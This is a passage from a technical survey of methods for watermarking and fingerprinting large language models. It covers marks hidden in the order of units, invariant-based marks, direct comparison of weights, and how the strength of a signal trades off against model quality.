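Fine-tuning changed every weight but left the units in the same order, so the owner still reads 11. The order has no effect on the training loss, so no gradient pushes the units back towards their original places. Training could change the message by accident only if it turned one unit into another.

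Fernandez and colleagues allow 256 possible orders for each group of units, so each group stores one byte. They reorder both the feed-forward units and the attention heads in each of LLaMA 7B's 32 layers, which gives a 64-byte message. Writing the message takes a few seconds and doesn't require a GPU.

They also use two other invariants. In the first, the owner multiplies some internal values by chosen factors and divides the next layer's weights by the same factors. The second uses the attention layers, which compare positions in the text through the product of two tables, W_Q and W_K. For any invertible matrix P,

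(W_Q P)(W_K (Pᵀ)⁻¹)ᵀ = W_Q P P⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ,

so the choice of P can carry a message too. LLaMA encodes positions by rotating pairs of values, which restricts P to rotating and rescaling the same pairs.

### Durability of the order

Fernandez and colleagues tested how many bytes of the message they could still read after four kinds of change to the model. The table gives the results of a fast reading that uses only 100 rows of each weight matrix. Where they also report a full reading, which takes about 20 minutes, the result is in brackets.

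| Invariant | Random noise | 3-bit quantization | 50% of weights pruned | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of units | 51.4% (99.6%) | 72.0% (100%) | 100% | 100% |
| Query and key tables | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Scaling | 100% | 98.1% (100%) | 100% | 100% |
| All three together | 60.8% (99.8%) | 70.0% (99.4%) | 100% | 100% |

These changes were harsh. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, far larger than a typical weight, and the quantization rounded each weight to one of eight evenly spaced values. The fine-tuning went through its training data three times, though the team tested the effect of fine-tuning on only one marked model.

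The message survives such noise because the owner compares many weights at once. Suppose weights have a typical size of 0.02 and a wrong order puts nearly all of them in the wrong place. With a million weights, the sum of squared differences is on average 800 higher for a wrong order than for the right one, with a standard deviation of only 57. With 10,000 weights, it is on average only 8 higher, with a standard deviation of 5.7, so several of the 255 wrong orders would have a lower sum than the right one by chance. The fast reading therefore makes errors that the full reading avoids.

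Half of the 64 bytes are more than enough to identify a recipient. Reading an unrelated model produces a random message, in which each byte matches a given recipient's with probability 1/256. With 100 recipients, the chance that at least 8 of the 64 bytes match any recipient's message is about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

Fernandez and colleagues did not test merging, but this mark would probably obstruct it. A merge averages weights in the same position, so it works only if those weights have the same function in both models. If a customer merged a reordered copy with a public relative of the same model, the merge would average units with different functions and produce a broken model. The customer could repair it only by matching up the units again, which would remove the message. LoRA adapters trained on the public version would not fit the reordered copy either.

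Reading the mark requires the original weights, and anyone who knows the method can shuffle the units again without harming the model. Fernandez and colleagues note that the owner could then still tell that the model was a copy, but not whose copy it was.

### A mark tied to quantities that reordering cannot change

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, designed a mark to survive such reshuffling. They first compute a table A from the embeddings of some common tokens and the model's query and key weights. They build it from products that reordering, rescaling and similar changes leave alone. They then pick 50 other places in the embedding table. At each one, they shuffle the token's embedding e with a secret permutation P and adjust a few of its numbers until

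A(Pe) = 0.

Suppose A has a single row, (1, 2, −1), and the shuffled embedding is (0.03, −0.01, 0.02). The product is 0.03 − 0.02 − 0.02 = −0.01. Changing the last number from 0.02 to 0.01 makes it zero. Putting the adjusted numbers in a different order, such as (0.01, 0.03, −0.01), gives 0.08, so the secret permutations are the key. Each user gets a different set.

Fine-tuning moves the products away from zero, so the owner compares the secret permutation with many random ones instead of testing for an exact zero. The owner uses the original embeddings to undo any reordering, recomputes A from the suspect model, and calculates the product at each of the 50 places with every permutation. A place passes if the secret permutation's product is among the 20% closest to zero. In an unmarked model, about 10 of the 50 places should pass by chance, so the owner might require 30.

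Guo and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Phi-3 4B and Gemma 2B. Detection stayed at 100% after quantization to 8 or 4 bits, except that it fell to 84% for the multi-user version on Gemma at 4 bits. It was also close to 100% after they pruned 10% of the units. Heavier pruning lowered detection, but they consider this irrelevant because the models' accuracy dropped sharply when more than 30% was pruned. That argument holds only for their pruning method. They did not try methods that use sample texts, which can remove half of a model's weights with less damage, as the tests on text watermarks showed.

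The models were fine-tuned for five epochs on subsets of 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 examples from one collection, and also on two other collections. Most of the marked places still ranked in the top 20%. This gives a calculated success rate of 99.96%, assuming each place has an 80% chance of passing and at least 30 of 50 must pass. With 100,000 users, the calculated chance of naming a wrong one was 0.007%. For Gemma, with a pass rate of about 70% and a threshold of 28, the success rate was 98.77% and the chance of naming a wrong user was 0.2%.

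These success rates come from a formula, not from tests on many fine-tuned models. The formula treats the 50 places as independent, although they all depend on the same table A. If fine-tuning distorts A, many places could fail together, and the real failure rate would be higher than calculated.

Several users might also average their copies. If eight do, each user's adjustments shrink to about an eighth of their size. Guo and colleagues measured how often the marked places still ranked in the top half, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. With one setting on Llama 3 8B, they could detect all eight users, but other settings could handle fewer. Users could not average copies marked by reordering units, because the units would not line up.

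### Resemblance that nobody planted

Both marks require the owner to have the original weights, which also let the owner compare the two models directly without planting a mark.

*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares two models' weights in two steps. It first pairs the columns of their embedding tables to give the greatest total similarity, which undoes any reordering. It then applies this pairing to the query and key tables in each layer and uses centred kernel alignment to measure how alike the tables are. This measure compares the pattern of similarities within one table with the pattern within the other, so rotating or rescaling a table doesn't change the result. The comparison takes under 30 seconds on one consumer GPU.

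The tests compared 60 derivatives with the models they came from, and also compared 90 pairs of unrelated models. Ordinary fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 had similarity scores from about 97% to 99.99%, while no unrelated pair scored above 1.5%. Even Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens, scored about 38%, which is 135 standard deviations above the average unrelated pair. The lowest-scoring derivative, a one-billion-weight model pruned from Llama 3 8B, scored about 4%, or 12 standard deviations above that average, so the method separated all the derivatives from all the unrelated pairs. But the 90 pairs came from only 20 models, too few to establish an error rate much below 1%, and the tests had no separate category for merges.

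Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) did include merges in *Ghost in the Transformer*. Their method, GhostSpec, compares singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in its main directions. It uses the singular values of the product W_Q W_Kᵀ and a similar product in the same layer, which are not affected by the changes that Fernandez and colleagues use to hide messages. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning mostly affects directions with small singular values, so GhostSpec compares the large ones. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, a SLERP merge involving Llama 2 7B scored 0.98 against Llama 2, and a copy with 70% of its weights pruned scored 0.97 after retraining.

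*FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compares activations instead of weights. It gives both models the same ten passages and uses a technique from brain imaging to find 64 groups of units in each model that tend to activate together. It then correlates the activity of every group in one model with every group in the other, and the score is the highest average correlation. It treats values above 0.5 as strong. Llama 2 7B Chat scored 0.83 against Llemma, a relative trained on a further 700 billion tokens.

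The gap between true derivatives and other models varies a good deal among the three methods.

| Method | Lowest score for a derivative | Highest score for models with no known common ancestor |
|---|---|---|
| AWM | About 4% | 1.5% |
| GhostSpec | 0.87 (Qwen2.5-Coder 14B and Qwen2.5 14B) | 0.78 (Llama 2 13B and Qwen1.5 14B) |
| FNF | 0.50 (Llama 2 7B Chat and a copy with half its weights pruned) | 0.38 (Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B) |

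GhostSpec's gap matters because Wang and colleagues applied the method to a real dispute. Pangu-Pro-MoE scored 0.93 against Qwen2.5 14B, higher than Qwen's own coding model did. Wang and colleagues call this a potential connection that needs further evidence, and the 0.78 score for two apparently unrelated models supports their caution. A similarity score also doesn't show which model came first.

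A high FNF score may reflect similar training instead of copying. The pair Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 3B scored 0.54, higher than the pruned copy of Llama 2 in the table, although two sizes of a model from the same developer need not share any weights.

This also affects the merging test. Liu, Ning and colleagues compared EvoLLM-JP, a merge of three models, with each of its parents and got scores of 0.96, 0.84 and 0.96. All three parents descend from Mistral 7B, but the test did not compare EvoLLM-JP with any Mistral descendant outside the merge. The scores link the merged model to the Mistral family, but they don't show that the method can pick out its parents.

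Even the random starting values of a model's weights can leave a trace. Tong and colleagues report in *SeedPrints* (2026) that this trace persists through prolonged training. They warn that recognising a model after fine-tuning is a much easier test, which may give a false sense of safety. The trace can be detected even if it is tiny in each weight, provided there are enough weights. With a billion weights, a correlation of only 0.001 between the final and starting values would be about 32 standard deviations above chance.

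Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (November 2026) used such traces mainly to identify the chips on which developers had created their models. The search covered about 6 trillion combinations of random seed and layout, so the best match by chance alone should reach about 8 standard deviations. For the six models that matched Blackwell chips, each model's strongest match was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations. Two of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, started from the same seed, so K3.1-Pro may be K3 with further training, though a developer can also start two separate training runs from the same seed.

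### What a planted mark adds

An owner who can inspect a suspect model's weights may therefore need no planted signal to show that the model was derived from theirs. Direct comparison of weights has worked after far more retraining than any published test has applied to a fingerprint or text watermark, and it also works on models released without a mark.

It cannot tell identical copies apart, though. If a developer licenses its model to 100 customers and a derivative appears online, the derivative resembles all 100 copies equally. Encoding a different message in the order of each copy's units could identify the customer, but this would not help with a public release, where everyone downloads the same file.

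A planted signal can also help a developer whose model is derived from another. WizardMath and Vicuna both scored above 99.9% against Llama 2 in the tests of Zeng and colleagues, so they must closely resemble each other. WizardMath's developers could not easily use such a score to show that a suspect model came from theirs rather than directly from Llama 2. A signal that only WizardMath carried could show this if it survived the suspect's later changes.

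In the running example, the company offers only an API, so the developer cannot compare weights or activations. Some methods compare unmarked models through their outputs, but they are less reliable. Wang and colleagues tested one, QueRE, which gave a perfect similarity score to Llama 2 7B and the unrelated OPT 6.7B, but only 0.09 to Llama 2 and the SLERP merge. Newer methods such as *SetPrint* (2026), which compares how two models' responses change, may be more reliable. For now, planted signals are most useful when a model is behind an API. A fingerprint or text watermark could give the developer enough evidence to ask a court for the weights, and a direct comparison could then test the claim.

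## The trade-off between a detectable signal and model quality

Hiding a message in the order of the hidden units does not reduce the model's quality, but the message can't be read through an API, and the developer in the running example needs a signal that can. If it uses a fingerprint or a text watermark instead, it must decide before release how strong to make the signal. A weak signal may not survive the company's German training and merge, but strengthening it may make the model worse for everyone who uses it.

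### How the strength settings work

In distilled KGW, the developer sets the signal's strength with the boost δ. If γ is 0.25 and the model has many equally good next tokens, a boost of 1 raises the share of green tokens from 25% to 48%, and a boost of 2 raises it to 71%. Doubling the boost doubles the increase in the green share, from 23 to 46 percentage points, but quadruples the KL divergence between the marked and original probabilities, from 0.12 to 0.47.

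For small boosts, the average score z and the divergence per token D are approximately

z ≈ δ√(Tγ(1 − γ)) and D ≈ δ²γ(1 − γ)/2, so z² ≈ 2TD.

The owner therefore needs a total divergence TD of about 8 to reach an average score of 4. That is 0.04 per token over 200 tokens, or 0.004 per token over 2,000. With ten times as much text, the owner needs a boost only about a third as large. Real text needs a larger boost than this, because grammar and subject matter leave the model little choice at many positions.

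The noise size ε in Unremovable follows the same rule. With many equally good tokens, D is about ε²/2, or 0.125 when ε is 0.5. A text with 100 distinct tokens then has an average score of √(2 × 100 × 0.125) = 5, as in the earlier example.

GaussMark has two settings, the noise size σ and the number of altered weights d. Zhao and colleagues prove that the average divergence from the original model is at most Cσ²d, where C depends on how sensitive the model's output is to changes in its weights. Doubling the noise quadruples this limit. Altering more weights also raises it, but makes the mark easier to detect, because the chance of missing a marked text falls exponentially with d.

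An owner can strengthen a set of fingerprints by planting more of them, training longer on each, or choosing answers that other models are less likely to give. All three can require larger changes to the weights, and those changes can affect ordinary replies.

### How much surviving signal is enough

How much of the signal has to survive depends on how much evidence the developer can collect.

In a 200-token reply tested for a KGW watermark with γ = 0.25, about 50 tokens would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If 80 are green, z is 4.9, which unmarked text would reach about once in two million attempts. If fine-tuning has reduced the count to 60, z is only 1.6, below the threshold of 2.33 for a 1% false-positive rate. But if the developer collects 800 tokens and 30% of them are still green, z is 3.3, which is above the threshold.

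The number of tokens needed is inversely proportional to the square of the excess. At a green share of 30%, the average score reaches the threshold at about 400 tokens, so about half of samples that long pass. To catch 99% of samples, the developer needs about 1,700 tokens per sample, or nine replies of 200 tokens. If the share falls to 26%, the average score doesn't reach the threshold until about 10,000 tokens. The replies must also differ from one another, since repeated pairs of tokens count only once.

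Fingerprints allow a similar calculation. Suppose the developer has planted 100 pairs, and an unrelated model gives each planted answer with a probability of 0.1%. If the developer requires at least three matches, the probability of a false alarm is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ − 100(0.001)(0.999⁹⁹) − 4,950(0.001²)(0.999⁹⁸),

or about 1.5 in 10,000. Now suppose that the company's changes have cut the chance of each planted answer to 10%. The same formula with 0.1 in place of 0.001 gives a 99.8% chance of at least three matches. A paper that reported a fingerprint success rate of 10% might describe this fingerprint as nearly lost, yet it would identify the derivative almost every time.

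Both results assume that the pairs succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that they come in ten groups of ten, and a model gives either all the answers in a group or none. One group is then enough to pass the test. The false-alarm rate rises to about 1%, and the detection rate falls to 65%. Something like this could happen if many prompts share one answer, or if a model learns to give that answer to unusual strings.

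The calculation also depends on the 0.1% chance rate. An unrelated model fine-tuned on material full of the planted answers might give them more often. At a chance rate of 1%, the same test would give a false positive for that model 8% of the time. The developer should therefore measure the rate on unmarked models that have had various kinds of further training, including the kind it suspects the company used.

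Plausible answers need a stricter test because an unrelated model may give some of them by chance. Nasery and colleagues chose Perinucleus answers with an average probability of 1.4% in the original model. If an unrelated model sampled its replies with the same probabilities, it would match three or more answers out of 100 about 17% of the time. Requiring eight matches would bring the false alarm rate back below 1 in 10,000, but the chance of detecting a model that retains 10% of the planted answers would drop from 99.8% to 79%. The problem is smaller if the service always picks the most probable token, because the original model never ranks a Perinucleus answer first.

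### More evidence from the same signal

*Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2026) gives an example of how much extra evidence can help. It studies federated learning, in which several data owners train a shared model without showing each other their data. Each participant sends weight changes to a central server, which combines them and may discard unusual ones. In the main tests, two of 30 participants trained on watermarked text. The paper's method, CamoMark, keeps their weight changes similar to everyone else's so that the server accepts them.

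To check a suspect model, a participant runs it on the watermarked training text and measures whether its predictions favour the green tokens. The team counted the watermark as detected if the p-value was below 0.05. They trained three small models on each of two text collections, then further fine-tuned, pruned or distilled each trained model.

The watermark was detectable in 33 of the 54 combinations of model, collection and later change when each participant tested only its own text (3.3% of the training data), and in all 54 when the two participants pooled their text (6.6%). Both tests examined the same models, so pooling doubled the evidence without strengthening the planted signal. In theory, combining two equally informative sets of text multiplies the score by √2. For the Qwen model trained on web text, before any later changes, this would lower the p-value from 0.019 to about 0.0017.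 The measured value was 0.001.

Huang and colleagues also increased the share of watermarked training data, to 10% with three participants and 13.3% with four, and again pooled all the text in one test. For Qwen, the p-value fell from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻¹¹. For Llama, it fell from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁷, although the lowest value came at 10%. For Pythia, the smallest model, it rose from 0.0008 to 0.104 at 10% and was 0.025 at 13.3%. More watermarked data therefore doesn't guarantee a clearer signal. Huang and colleagues ran these tests before any later changes to the models, so the results don't show whether a larger share makes the signal last longer.

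### The price of a stronger boost

Scharff and colleagues varied δ in a small model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, while training the watermark to survive merging. They then merged each marked model with the unmarked one in equal shares. The detection rates were measured at a 1% false-positive rate, and the perplexity is that of the marked model before the merge.

| Boost δ | Detection before merging | Detection after merging | Perplexity |
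|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 55% | 12% | 4.98 |
| 2.0 | 96% | 60% | 6.25 |
| 2.3 | 98% | 77% | 6.69 |
| 2.5 | 99% | 89% | 7.11 |
| 2.7 | 99% | 90% | 7.82 |

Raising the watermark strength δ from 2.0 to 2.5 increases detection by only 3 percentage points before merging but by 30 points afterwards. Once nearly every text passes the test, a stronger watermark barely raises the detection rate, but the added strength still protects against dilution. A developer who tested only the unmodified model would probably stop at 2.0. Raising δ from 2.5 to 2.7 increases perplexity by another 0.7 with almost no further gain.

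For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the team chose a δ of 2.3. The table compares the unmarked model with two marked versions, one made by standard distillation and one by merge-adversarial training (MAT).

| Measure | Unmarked | Standard distillation | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, English | 3.81 | 5.39 | 5.69 |
| Perplexity, German | 3.98 | 5.66 | 5.59 |
| Perplexity, French | 4.55 | 5.93 | 5.46 |
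| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.8% | 67.5% | 67.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 61.9% | 58.5% | 59.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.0% | 82.5% | 81.9% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 44.0% | 42.0% | 42.3% |

The watermark raised perplexity by between 0.9 and 1.9. Most of that increase seems to come from the boost, because the same watermark applied at sampling, with no change to the weights, gave similar perplexities of 5.6 to 5.7. Benchmark scores fell proportionally less, by 1 to 3.4 points. These drops are unlikely to be noise, since both watermarked models scored below the original on all seven benchmarks.

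Bakshi and colleagues varied the strength of several watermarks in Llama 2 7B to compare their detection rates at equal perplexity. At a perplexity of about 13.3 and a false-positive rate of 1%, detectors identified at least 99.9% of texts marked with OpenStamp, about 87% of those marked with Unremovable, and between 45% and 55% of those marked with GaussMark or distilled KGW.

Some of OpenStamp's lead comes from its detector, the log-likelihood ratio. Owners of the other watermarks could adopt this detector without reducing model quality, even after releasing their models.

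How strong the signal must be also depends on the kind of text the model writes. In the same study, at a 0.1% false-positive rate, Unremovable detected 99.7% of marked continuations of scientific papers but only 87% of marked continuations of Wikipedia articles. A strength chosen using one kind of text may therefore be too weak for another.

### The cost of fingerprints

A fingerprint affects ordinary replies only as a side effect of training, so it can do much less harm than a text watermark. *MergePrint* reports scores on ten benchmarks before and after planting two kinds of fingerprint. The table gives the average absolute change in score and the score on GSM8K.

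| Model | Fingerprint | Average change | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath | None | – | 41.3% |
| WizardMath | Instructional Fingerprinting | 0.92 points | 37.8% |
| WizardMath | MergePrint without the prompt search | 0.60 points | 39.7% |
| WizardMath | MergePrint | 0.15 points | 41.2% |
| Llama 2 Chat | None | – | 22.4% |
| Llama 2 Chat | Instructional Fingerprinting | 1.21 points | 18.2% |
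| Llama 2 Chat | MergePrint without the prompt search | 0.54 points | 23.2% |
| Llama 2 Chat | MergePrint | 0.45 points | 23.2% |

An average change of about one point can include a larger loss on a single benchmark. With Instructional Fingerprinting, WizardMath lost 3.5 points on school mathematics, a twelfth of its score in the subject it was built for, while gaining slightly on several other benchmarks. MergePrint lowered WizardMath's GSM8K score by less than a tenth of a point, which is one problem out of 1,319.

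According to the MergePrint paper, Instructional Fingerprinting changes the model more because it uses more training steps. MergePrint needs less training because it first searches for a suitable prompt. In the paper's tests, the fingerprint that survived merging best also changed the model least.

The choice of answers matters more for large numbers of fingerprints. Nasery and colleagues planted 1,024 fingerprints in Llama 3.1 8B and measured its average score on OpenLLM, a standard collection of tests. When they paired prompts with random answers, natural prompts lowered the score more than random strings did, apparently because random strings are so unlike ordinary text that the model can memorise them separately. With earlier designs that used natural prompts, a model could hold only a few hundred fingerprints before its quality fell significantly, compared with 24,576 with Perinucleus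 answers.

The two Perinucleus settings, the threshold t and the number of candidate answers k, can also be fairly high before they noticeably harm the model. The OpenLLM score stayed roughly level until t passed 0.9, and for k up to about 10.

Raising k above the 3 used in the main experiments would give stronger evidence. With k = 10, an owner with 100 fingerprints needs 37 matches, instead of about 60, to bring the bound on the probability of a false claim below one in a million. This would help an owner whose fingerprints have partly faded, provided that the less probable answers last as well as the more probable ones. The quality measurements don't show whether they do, and an answer that was less likely in the original model may be easier to lose.

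### Stronger signals without worse text

The rule z² ≈ 2TD implies that a detectable watermark must move the model's probabilities away from the original ones, but not that the new probabilities must be worse. Zhao and colleagues base MarkTune on this distinction. The original model imitates good text imperfectly, so a marked model can move away from it and still write equally well.

MarkTune begins by adding a small amount of GaussMark noise ξ to the model. The model then writes continuations of web text, and reinforcement learning makes continuations with a strong watermark more likely. The training maximises

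average of ψ(y) − λ × L_reg,

where ψ(y) is GaussMark's detection score for a continuation y, L_reg is a penalty for poor text, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. A small λ favours the signal and a large one favours quality.

The usual penalty for drifting from the original model works directly against the reward for a detectable watermark, because that drift makes the watermark detectable. In MarkTune, Zhao and colleagues instead penalize the model's error in predicting text written by people, or its divergence from a stronger model of the same family. With the usual penalty, MarkTune did no better than GaussMark at equal quality.

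The MarkTune paper uses a simplified model to explain why the substitution could help. Let θ be the original weights and θ* the weights that would produce the best text. GaussMark publishes θ + ξ, while an ideal version of MarkTune would publish θ* + ξ. Quality peaks at θ*, so it changes little nearby. A small step of size s from θ* in a direction that strengthens the watermark raises the detection score in proportion to s but lowers quality only in proportion to s².

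The table gives results for 200-token texts at a 1% false-positive rate. "Answers" are long replies to questions from an online forum.

| Model and text | Unmarked: perplexity | GaussMark: detection | GaussMark: perplexity | MarkTune: detection | MarkTune: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, news | 4.92 | 79% | 5.16 | 96% | 5.04 |
| Qwen3 4B, answers | 2.67 | 73% | 2.83 | 94% | 2.78 |
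| Llama 2 7B, news | 6.55 | 71% | 6.78 | 98% | 6.75 |
| Llama 2 7B, answers | 7.86 | 62% | 8.13 | 93% | 8.19 |

In three of the four tests, MarkTune produced both a stronger signal and a lower perplexity than GaussMark. In the fourth, detection rose by 31 points and perplexity by 0.06. Some of the improvement in perplexity may come from the extra training on human text, which could help an unmarked model too. MarkTune also did substantially better than GaussMark on tests of mathematics and especially programming. GaussMark has to change the weights much more to reach a useful signal with noise alone.

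MarkTune's higher initial detection rate also helps after release. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the marked models on web text with LoRA, MarkTune's detection rate fell no faster than those of GaussMark and distilled KGW, so it was still well above both after 1,500 steps.

Merge-adversarial training (MAT) makes the signal more durable without making it stronger at the start, and it reduces quality little more than standard distillation does. Perplexity was slightly higher with MAT in English and slightly lower in German and French. When Scharff and colleagues merged the German and mathematics models, the merged models were about equally capable, scoring 76.5% on GSM8K with MAT and 76.7% without it.

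This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the merge training, because the MAT version boosted only the 100 most probable tokens at each position, while the standard version boosted green tokens throughout the vocabulary. In the team's smaller experiments, this restriction lowered perplexity, so it may have offset some of the loss in quality from the merge training.

Two other watermarks, AAR and KTH, allow a fairer test because the team trained them with MAT but without the restriction. With AAR, MAT raised perplexity from 5.27 to 5.68 and the share of repeated three-token runs from 7.3% to 9.3%. With KTH, it lowered perplexity from 6.8 to 6.2. Any loss of quality was small compared with the gain in detection after an equal merge, from below 10% to nearly 90%.

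After further training on French, the MAT model scored 54.4% on MMLU, compared with 60.9% for the standard version. After training on German or mathematics, the two versions differed by only about a point, so the French result may be due to chance in one training run. A developer would still want to fine-tune a marked model in several ways before release and check that it learns as well as an unmarked one.

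### What perplexity misses

Most of these comparisons rely on perplexity, and a watermark can leave it unchanged while damaging the text. Zhao and colleagues tested a sampling-time watermark called Gumbel-max on Qwen3 4B. The watermarked news text had a perplexity of 4.89, slightly better than the unmarked model's 4.92. But 18% of its three-token runs were repeats, compared with 4% for the unmarked model. It also scored 0.74 on MAUVE, a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely a model's texts as a group resemble human ones, compared with 0.98 for the unmarked model.

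Perplexity can also fail to reveal a loss of ability. When Scharff and colleagues fine-tuned their standard watermarked model on mathematics, the perplexity of its English text rose only from 5.39 to 5.41, but its score fell by 4.7 points on ARC-Challenge and 4.3 on MMLU. The fine-tuning caused those losses, not the watermark, but perplexity would not have revealed similar damage from a watermark either.

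Huang and colleagues conclude that their watermark does not make models less useful, and perplexity on general web text rose by at most 1.6%. The largest rise was in a Qwen model trained on instructions, which scored 27.9% on MMLU, compared with 34.9% for a model trained without watermarks or filtering. Guessing would score 25%. The server's filter also discarded some participants' updates, so the watermark may not have caused the drop, but a small rise in perplexity is not enough reason to dismiss a drop this large.

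Readers also can't compare perplexities between papers. Bakshi and colleagues had Llama 2 7B write 200-token continuations of news stories and scored them with Llama 2 13B. Zhao and colleagues used the same models, length and news collection. Yet Bakshi and colleagues measured a perplexity of about 13.3 for OpenStamp text, while Zhao and colleagues measured 6.75 for MarkTune text and 6.55 for unmarked text. A gap that wide comes more from how each team measured perplexity than from the watermarks.

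Both teams cite a 2024 study in which Ajith, Singh and Pruthi found that perplexity does not reliably predict how a watermark affects performance on real tasks, so both also ran benchmarks. Bakshi and colleagues found no meaningful difference between OpenStamp and the unmarked Llama 2 on ARC-Challenge, BoolQ and HellaSwag. But in all three benchmarks, the model chooses among given answers. A small shift in probabilities changes its choice only when two options are nearly tied, and the model doesn't write long text in which errors could accumulate.

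A watermark is more likely to damage long outputs that must be exactly right. Suppose a model working as an agent has to write a file path of 20 tokens and gives each correct token a probability of 99%. It gets the whole path right 82% of the time. A KGW watermark with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2 lowers the probability of a correct token to 97.4% if the token is red and raises it to 99.6% if it is green, assuming that green tokens hold a quarter of the wrong tokens' probability. If fifteen of the correct tokens are red and five are green, the chance of a correct path falls to 67%. Always choosing the most probable token would avoid this harm, but many services sample instead. None of the benchmarks in these studies has a model carry out long tasks with tools, so a developer whose customers build agents should test that separately.

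### A guarantee that depends on what the user knows

The link between signal and quality might also protect the owner, if nobody could remove a watermark without making the text worse. Christ and colleagues prove a result of this kind for Unremovable. Their theorem assumes, roughly, that the person altering the model knows little about good text beyond what the marked model reveals. Any such guarantee needs a limit like this, because someone with enough text and computing power could train an unmarked model from scratch.

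Gloaguen and colleagues argue that these assumptions are unrealistic. Fine-tuning a model on web pages brings in outside knowledge of how people write, and in their tests, full fine-tuning of this kind badly weakened Unremovable. Even a signal that survives all such ordinary changes may fail against someone who tries to remove it.
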